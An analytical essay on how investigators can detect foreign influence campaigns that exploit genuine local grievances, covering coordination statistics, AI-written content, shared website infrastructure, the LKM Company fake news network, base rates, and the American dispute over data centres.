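Fact-checking won't detect an indirect campaign that uses true claims. Power bills near the proposed factory may really have risen, and most of the people complaining about them may really be residents. *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims* (Richards, 2026) quotes Alethea, an American threat-intelligence company, as saying that foreign actors often don't invent falsehoods, "likely because they have realized they do not need to". Asking who benefits doesn't help much either, because the posts never mention the factory and so give readers no reason to wonder what a foreign government would gain from them.

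That leaves investigators to study behaviour, including how accounts act together, who runs the websites, who pays whom, and what operators wrote in leaked files or in requests to an AI company. Most of this evidence is better at showing that people are working together than at showing what they want.

### Accounts that act together

Coordination detectors look for accounts that post identical text, post at the same time, or push the same links and hashtags. Many campaigns still leave such traces. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) found that coordinated accounts at the start of the war relied on copied text and concentrated retweeting, despite widespread worry that campaigns are becoming more sophisticated.

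Sincere people also act together, though. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) points out that viral trends and memes line up people's activity without anyone planning it. For example, many people in a county may share the same article on the evening their power bills arrive.

*Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä, 2026) tests whether accounts could have acted close together by coincidence. For each pair of accounts that acted on the same thing, such as a link or a hashtag, it measures the average time gap between the two accounts' actions. A computer then generates 100 random sets of action times, following a rule about how independent people behave, and counts how often the average gap is as short as the real one. This gives a p-value, the chance that two independent accounts would have acted so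 close together.

The choice of rule strongly affects which accounts look suspicious. One of the four rules tested keeps the date of each action and the account's usual daily rhythm but doesn't allow for people reacting to the same item, so two residents who share a news story minutes after it appears look suspicious. Another rule draws the times from when everyone was sharing that story, which makes the same two residents look ordinary.

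Iannucci and colleagues also worked out how closely a group has to act together before any test could reliably detect it. The table applies their formula to invented numbers. For comparison, independent accounts have a typical p-value (a geometric mean) of 0.37.

| Accounts in the discussion | Coordinated accounts | Typical p-value above which no test is reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50 | 0.23 |
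| 10,000 | 10 | 0.11 |
| 500 | 10 | 0.14 |

Ten accounts can coordinate much more closely than fifty before anyone could notice, and looking for them in a small local forum helps only a little. A campaign aimed at five county commissioners may need no more than ten accounts. Combining different kinds of evidence makes detection easier. If links, hashtags, replies and reposts each give an independent signal of equal strength, each signal needs to be only half as strong as it would if used alone.

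The researchers tested the method on 26 operations with known members, and it matched those members better than earlier methods. But software could nearly always find some group that acted together more than chance allows, even when that group wasn't the operation, so a tight cluster of accounts is poor evidence of a campaign by itself. Earlier studies had suggested, for example, that several states were coordinating their influence operations with each other. *Beyond Interaction Patterns* (Iannucci and colleagues, 2025) retested those claims and reported that the statistical evidence disappeared once the comparison included ordinary accounts.

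### Campaigns written by AI

Language models can give every account its own wording, and people can barely distinguish the result from human writing. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) cites an accuracy of 50% to 52%, where guessing would give 50%, and adds that automated detectors are unreliable on short texts. Even knowing that a chatbot wrote a comment would be weak evidence of a campaign, since a real resident can use one to write to the council.

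Investigators can instead compare the meaning of many posts. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) measured text similarity in *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) and reported that six accounts each posted near-identical messages in eight to twelve campaigns. DFRLab also warned that journalists covering the same election use the same names and terms, so high similarity alone doesn't prove coordination. Repeated matches across campaigns are stronger evidence than similar posts within one campaign.

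*TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) is the most informative recent test of AI-written campaigns, and it used Telegram, where public channels broadcast to subscribers. The researchers collected 1.07 million messages that 195 channels posted between March and August 2025, a period that included the war between Iran and Israel. They then added campaigns written by a language model, so they knew exactly which messages belonged to the campaigns. Researchers studying real operations rarely know this. They usually rely on lists of accounts that platforms removed, which over-represent the kinds of operations platforms already know how to find.

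Detectors that looked for identical text, shared links or simultaneous posting failed once a campaign stopped showing those patterns. A detector that compared the meaning of messages did better. It found loud campaigns, even when their messages were in different languages, but missed quiet ones. An indirect campaign in one county would probably be quiet, so this detector could miss it.

The meaning-based detector also wrongly flagged channels with some political perspectives more often than others. Suppose two political camps run 500 sincere campaigns each, and a detector wrongly flags 8% of one camp's and 2% of the other's. It wrongly flags only 5% of the campaigns overall, but 40 of those 50 campaigns belong to the same camp.

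Antonakaki and Ioannidis repeated the test in a simulated Telegram whose channels were AI agents, and every detector failed. The simulated channels' ordinary messages were about 40 times more alike in meaning than real ones, so the planted campaign didn't stand out. The simulation had matched the daily rise and fall of real activity fairly well, with a correlation of 0.86, which shows that a simulation can reproduce activity patterns and still be useless for testing a detector.

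Operators also change their habits when platforms catch them. *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (2026) trains simulated operators to avoid detection, attract engagement or do both, then trains a detector against them in order of difficulty. This should prepare the detector for the changes in behaviour that the simulation covers. *On Capturing the Narrative* (2026) notes that studies of whole campaigns are often retrospective and may not carry over to new tactics.

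None of these studies reports results on a campaign known to be indirect. They measure whether a detector finds accounts that belong together. An operator who recruits real residents, or persuades an existing group to post, may leave few such accounts to find.

### Shared infrastructure

A network that publishes its own websites leaves a different kind of trace, because someone has to register the domain names and rent the servers. France's monitoring agency, VIGINUM (2024), described five pro-Russian news sites aimed at audiences in countries such as Spain, Britain and the United States. All five had the same registration date in June 2023, the same page design and the same IP address, on a server in Russia.

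Advertising codes can lead investigators to the business behind a site, because the code determines which account receives the income. DFRLab's *Russia's so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025) found the same code on the website of Tigerweb, a web agency, and on several sites that had published Russian-language news for particular Russian and Ukrainian cities. Investigators suspect that the sites for Ukrainian cities were early versions of the network VIGINUM had described.

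The method works on any government's sites. Lawfare describes a family of news sites linked to the Pentagon, with editions in languages including Russian, Tagalog and Korean, that appear to share a codebase. But shared software is weaker evidence of a connection than a shared server or advertising account, because thousands of unrelated sites may use the same publishing system. Commercial work also makes it harder to identify a sponsor. Graphika found accounts from Spamouflage, the pro-Chinese network that attacked Lynas, promoting material from fake news sites where Chinese public relations firms placed articles for clients. A shared network could therefore indicate a common political sponsor or only a common supplier.

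### The LKM Company network

LKM Company, a French advertising agency, ran roughly 70 fake news sites with Claude's help. On 11 September 2025, Anthropic noticed that sites in the network had published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. The tone varied to suit each region.

Five news sites could publish within three minutes of each other without being part of a campaign. Newspapers that subscribe to the same agency, for example, might run its story automatically within minutes. The timing would look damning if unrelated sites published at random moments in the day, because the chance of all five articles falling within three minutes would then be about one in ten billion, but news sites don't publish at random. Even on Telegram, Antonakaki and Ioannidis found that one in ten forwarded messages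 went out within about two minutes of the original.

The infrastructure was stronger evidence. LKM had registered the addresses from France within ten weeks in mid-2025, and all the sites ran from one installation of the software under one operator's account. This ruled out the possibility that the sites were unrelated newsrooms that happened to buy the same news. It didn't by itself show anything improper, because a legitimate newspaper chain may also run dozens of local titles from one system and publish the same article in all of them.

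Deception distinguished LKM from a newspaper chain. Its sites posed as independent local newsrooms with journalists who didn't exist. More than 250 fake accounts commented on the articles, and LKM's operators had created most of them in June and July 2025, while setting up the sites. The operators also rewrote individual stories with opposite political slants for different audiences, which an ordinary publisher would have little reason to do.

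The evidence for coordination is overwhelming, and Anthropic could name the company responsible. The evidence for the network's purpose is much weaker. The sites published 318 articles about Congo, which typically backed the Congolese government on mineral deals and Rwanda. These were less than 4% of their output, but most of the fake personas that followed the network in its first weeks also had ties to Congo. Anthropic thought one or more customers might have a stake in the conflict, but it couldn't confirm who they were and found no evidence that any government was directing the work.

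A government, a mining company or a wealthy individual could have paid for those articles. The other 96% may have served different clients, or mainly raised the sites' search rankings, which Anthropic says the articles were designed to do. Even with access to the operator's prompts, the investigators didn't find out what the client wanted.

### Money, leaks and prompts

Payments, such as those to the people who painted stars of David in Paris, connect a campaign to its sponsor better than posting times do. Tax filings can also clear people. When an investor accused a small Utah nonprofit of taking millions of dollars from the Chinese Communist Party, NPR looked up its accounts. WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm*, a copy of NPR's story, reports that the group's revenue in 2024 was about $200,000, about the same as in each of the previous ten years.

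But foreign money doesn't prove foreign control, since a donor may support a group that already agrees with them. A group without foreign money may still be under foreign control. The staff of the Russian-run think tank in Latin America apparently didn't know who employed them.

Leaked documents, like those from the Social Design Agency, can reveal a campaign's aim, but nobody can rely on a leak, and leaks usually come long after the campaign.

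AI companies may see that kind of evidence much earlier. Anthropic says that social media sites usually see an operation once its posts are circulating, whereas Anthropic may see it while the operators are still choosing targets and writing material. The evidence can include a plain statement of the operation's purpose, like the one in the UAE operator's doctrine file.

An AI planning tool may make a campaign easier to detect in one respect. For the tool to choose a surface issue that would delay a factory, the operator has to tell it that delaying the factory is the goal. An operator who asks which grievance would stop the factory's permit has put in writing the link between the grievance and the factory that the campaign is supposed to hide. A request only for angry comments about power bills would not reveal that link.

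A record of a campaign's planning helps investigators only if somebody other than the operator can read it. CopyCop, a Russian network of more than 300 fake media sites, runs language models on its own computers, where no AI company can see how they are used, according to Recorded Future's *Inside the CopyCop Playbook*. The security firm could still find the websites. Its report *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) counted at least 200 new ones in about six months. The firm also judged that changes such as the switch to open-source models had made the network only marginally more resilient. Running a model locally hides the planning but not the published sites. Investigators lose little by this when a campaign openly attacks Ukraine, because anyone can read the sites and guess the aim. They lose more when a campaign is indirect, because the planning is then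 the evidence they most need.

### From coordination to a strategic aim

Suppose investigators have shown that foreign accounts are posting about a county's power bills. There are several possible explanations, and they predict different things. The sponsor may have directed a campaign against the factory. The operators may instead be opportunists who use any popular dispute to gain followers, earn advertising money or make the country look bad. Or the campaign may be entirely domestic in origin, with the foreign accounts playing only a minor part.

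| | Foreign direction | Foreign opportunism | Domestic campaigning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Activity follows each new project in the industry, sometimes before local people object | Activity follows national news and drops when attention moves on | Activity follows permits, hearings and bills |
| Choice of issue | The complaint changes from place to place, but the industry under attack stays the same | Many unrelated issues, chosen for the attention they get | The complaint stays the same whoever causes it |
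| Links across countries | The same accounts or money oppose the sponsor's competitors in several countries | The same accounts post about unrelated subjects in several countries | Mostly local, with open ties to national groups |

The accounts that attacked Lynas, an Australian company, fit the first explanation well, because they later attacked a Canadian and an American rare-earth company that had just announced new projects. Alethea's examples fit the second better. Richards lists pro-Russian accounts, Chinese state media and Iranian media that all spread criticism of American data centres, along with fake pages that appear to operate from Bangladesh. These groups are unlikely to share a plan, but they can all see that the subject is popular.

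The most useful test is probably whether a group also opposes similar projects by companies from the suspected sponsor's country. Residents who are worried about well water should object to any factory that threatens it, while a directed campaign would ignore factories owned by those companies. However, the test requires several comparable projects, and most local groups only ever fight the one near them.

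Commercial operators can mislead investigators on all of these points. LKM's sites covered six continents and took opposite political sides, which looks like opportunism, but one client may still have had a very specific aim. A careful planner could also imitate the domestic pattern by posting only around hearings and keeping each county's accounts separate. If a campaign fits all three explanations, investigators should treat it as unexplained.

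### Testing a thousand local campaigns

If foreign steering is rare, even a good test for it would mostly flag campaigns that no foreign state steers. Suppose a foreign state steers 10 of 1,000 local campaigns. A test with 90% sensitivity flags 9 of those 10. If the test also has 95% specificity, it clears 95% of the other 990 and wrongly flags about 50.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
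| Foreign-steered | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Domestic | About 50 | About 940 | 990 |
| Total | About 59 | About 941 | 1,000 |

Of the 59 campaigns the test flags, only 9 (about 15%) are foreign-steered. A newspaper that published the whole list would wrongly accuse about five in six of the groups on it. For half of the flagged campaigns to be foreign-steered, the test would need a specificity of about 99.1%.

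A second test can help a lot if its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's. Applying such a test, of the same quality, to the 59 campaigns the first test flagged would leave about 8 steered and 2 or 3 domestic ones, so about 77% of the accusations would be right. But if both tests respond to the same thing, such as a sudden burst of posts after a bill increase, the second will flag most of the same innocent groups. Pairing posting times with tax records is therefore better than pairing them with hashtags.

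These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how many local campaigns a foreign state steers. No published test has a measured sensitivity or specificity for this task, because researchers have no collection of known indirect campaigns to measure them on. If AI planning makes steering more common, a larger share of flagged campaigns will be steered. If it also makes steered campaigns look more domestic, the test's sensitivity will fall. With 20 steered campaigns and a sensitivity of 45%, the test would still catch only 9, and the share of flagged campaigns that were steered would be about as low as before.

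People can also ruin a good test for steering by checking only whether foreign accounts are present. Such accounts post throughout the American debate about data centres, so this check would flag every local group that opposes a data centre.

### American opposition to data centres

American opposition to data centres grew quickly. In *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, Masley (2026) cites polls of registered voters by the climate news outlet Heatmap. Voters were evenly split over a nearby data centre in August 2025, but 71% opposed one by May 2026. A change that fast can make people suspect that somebody organised it.

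Foreign accounts did take part in the debate. OpenAI described some of them in June 2026, in its report on the accounts that blamed data centres for household power bills. On 27 August the social network X announced that it had found a suspected Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts, 200 of which had posted about American AI and energy policy. Walker (2026) covered the announcement for Axios under the headline *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage*, although, according to the article's own summary, polls showed that the opposition was already widespread.

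Stan (2026), in *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience*, reports that Darren Linvill of Clemson University then searched an archive of suspended accounts for "capacityauction", an obscure hashtag visible in X's screenshots, and found 90 posts, all from January. He identified at least 59 of the accounts. Each had posted two or three times, mostly with links to local news, before X suspended it. None had any engagement, and Linvill said that no real people saw the posts about data centers.

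OpenAI had reported the same hashtag in June, so the two companies were probably describing one campaign. A reader who treated the reports as separate discoveries would count the same evidence of Chinese activity twice.

Americans, meanwhile, kept voting against data centres. CNBC counted 41 local measures on the ballot in ten states on 3 November 2026 (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). Voters backed restrictions or bans in all but one (Trapnell, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, 2026). For the year to mid-November, 46 of 47 measures had restrictive results (McCauley, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, 2026).

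The way these measures reached the ballot also points to domestic campaigning. *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers* (Byrne, 2026) found that 31 of the 38 measures planned by September had qualified through citizens' petitions. A fake account can't sign a petition that election officials check against the voter roll. It could in theory persuade a real voter to sign, but not if nobody sees its posts.

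Some officials and investors still blamed China. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said some of the opposition was "foreign-sourced dark money", and the chairman of the House energy committee asked the FBI's director and two presidential advisers for a briefing on Chinese influence. Collins (2026), in *Republicans call on FBI to investigate anti-datacenter sentiment as a Chinese psyop*, notes that Republicans led 55% of the opposition. Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) reports that pro-AI groups believed China and its proxies were behind a barrage of bot-driven messages, while critics thought the industry was using China as a bogeyman.

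A case in Utah shows the harm a false accusation of foreign influence can do. Kevin O'Leary, a television personality and investor in a huge data centre there, said on Fox News that a "deep dig into the IP addresses" had uncovered two Chinese "cells" in the state. The supposed cells were the nonprofit whose tax filings NPR checked and a consultancy that works for Democratic candidates. O'Leary also named individual employees, some of whom had already left. According to Richards, O'Leary later admitted having "no evidence" and now faces a defamation lawsuit. Residents had their own concerns about the project, and some sued because they felt nobody had properly consulted them.

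OpenAI, which needs data centres, published its report in the middle of this argument. TechSpot noted that a sceptic would expect OpenAI to want opposition to data centres to look like a Chinese campaign. It also objected to OpenAI's wording that the accounts had "claimed" electricity prices were rising, since Bloomberg had found increases of up to 267% in areas near data centres. Gizmodo criticised the report's political use in its headline, *OpenAI Adds Fuel to Republican Drive to Label Anti-Data Center Movement*. WIRED's *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers* quoted experts who doubted the claims about Chinese funding and thought any interference was adding to existing tensions.

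These are fair criticisms of how people might use the report, but they don't undermine its main findings. Linvill had no stake in data centres and confirmed that the posts existed and that they failed. Ben Nimmo of OpenAI told reporters that "the debate existed already" and that there were no signs the operators had succeeded. OpenAI should still have expected many people to read only the headline.

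Alethea's analysis is open to a stronger objection, although Richards accepts that its individual facts are right. Most of its examples are of foreign outlets and accounts repeating American journalism, such as thermal images of data centres that PBS had broadcast, often for readers outside the United States. Alethea told Richards that its analysis "does not attempt to measure impact", yet it warned that such activity could lead to stalled permits and abandoned projects, which nobody could know without measuring impact.

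The best case for a real foreign connection comes from Georgia. *China-Tied Socialist Group Behind ‘Citizens’ Who Blocked $1.6B ‘Racist’ Data Center* (Catenacci, 2026), an article in the conservative *Washington Free Beacon*, reports that a local chapter of the Party for Socialism and Liberation helped residents defeat a data centre near Atlanta. It says the party has links to China and the backing of Neville Roy Singham, a wealthy American. Masley, who favours markets and growth and has no sympathy for these groups, accepts that they helped to block projects in one or two places, along with "lots of angry locals".

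This is more serious than 90 unread posts, because the project was stopped. But an American socialist party has its own reasons to oppose a large technology project, and the residents' complaints about pollution, noise and power bills are common. To show that China directed the party, an investigator would need an instruction, money given for this purpose, or evidence that the party ignored projects that suited China. To show that the party's help made a difference, they would also need a reason to think the residents would have lost without it.

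On the evidence so far, foreign opportunism and domestic campaigning explain almost everything about the data centre dispute. A hidden campaign in a particular county is still possible. Linvill couldn't rule out that China was quietly paying influencers, though he saw no need for it to do so. National figures would hardly change if a foreign campaign had influenced one vote in forty. But they do mean that anyone alleging such a campaign in a county should start with a low estimate of its likelihood and produce evidence about that county.

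### Who looks for these campaigns

Platforms can see login patterns, devices and IP addresses that outsiders can't. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*, DiResta (2026) explains that these signals might show that a network operates from China, but they don't always show who runs it, whether the government directs it or whether it achieves anything. Outside researchers can follow a network across several platforms and check the platforms' conclusions.

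Researchers in the United States used to analyze influence operations regularly. Between 2019 and 2024, the Stanford Internet Observatory published more than 70 analyses of networks that platforms had removed and other coordinated operations, including one that Pentagon contractors ran. In one case from 2022, six networks linked to China and Iran had posted 705,864 tweets aimed at the midterm elections, and 84% of the tweets got no likes. Without that analysis, the public would have known how much the networks posted but not how little response they got.

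Much of this system is gone. The State Department has dismantled its Global Engagement Center, which tracked foreign propaganda, after critics accused it of helping to censor Americans. DiResta disputes that, but isn't neutral because she helped run the research partnership accused of doing the censoring. She says the center sent the partnership 15 relevant tips in 2020, none of them requests for censorship, and that the partnership passed nine to platforms. X's announcement in August was its first public takedown in years, and Stan notes that X named no accounts or operator. Linvill could check the announcement only because Clemson had kept its own data and X's screenshots happened to show a rare hashtag.

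European governments still do more of this work themselves. VIGINUM publishes technical details such as registration dates and server locations, so other researchers can test its conclusions, as DFRLab did a year later. The EU's diplomatic service has a team that monitors foreign manipulation, and the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to keep public archives of advertisements and give approved researchers access to some data. These measures are most useful against networks that post or advertise on a large scale, and would reveal much less about a dozen people writing to a county board.

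Disclosure rules have a similar gap. The Foreign Agents Registration Act makes lobbyists who comply visible and gives prosecutors a charge to bring against those who don't, but only after someone has found them. A covert sponsor doesn't register. Someone who unknowingly works for a foreign state can't disclose it, and a resident who repeats its arguments for free has nothing to disclose.

A county board can protect its decision without solving these problems. It can ask people who submit comments for a name and address, check a sample, and commission a small poll of residents. These steps would expose fake commenters regardless of who created them, and would treat every real resident's complaint the same way. They wouldn't stop a campaign that had made real residents angrier, but the board would have to address those residents' complaints on their merits because their anger would be real.
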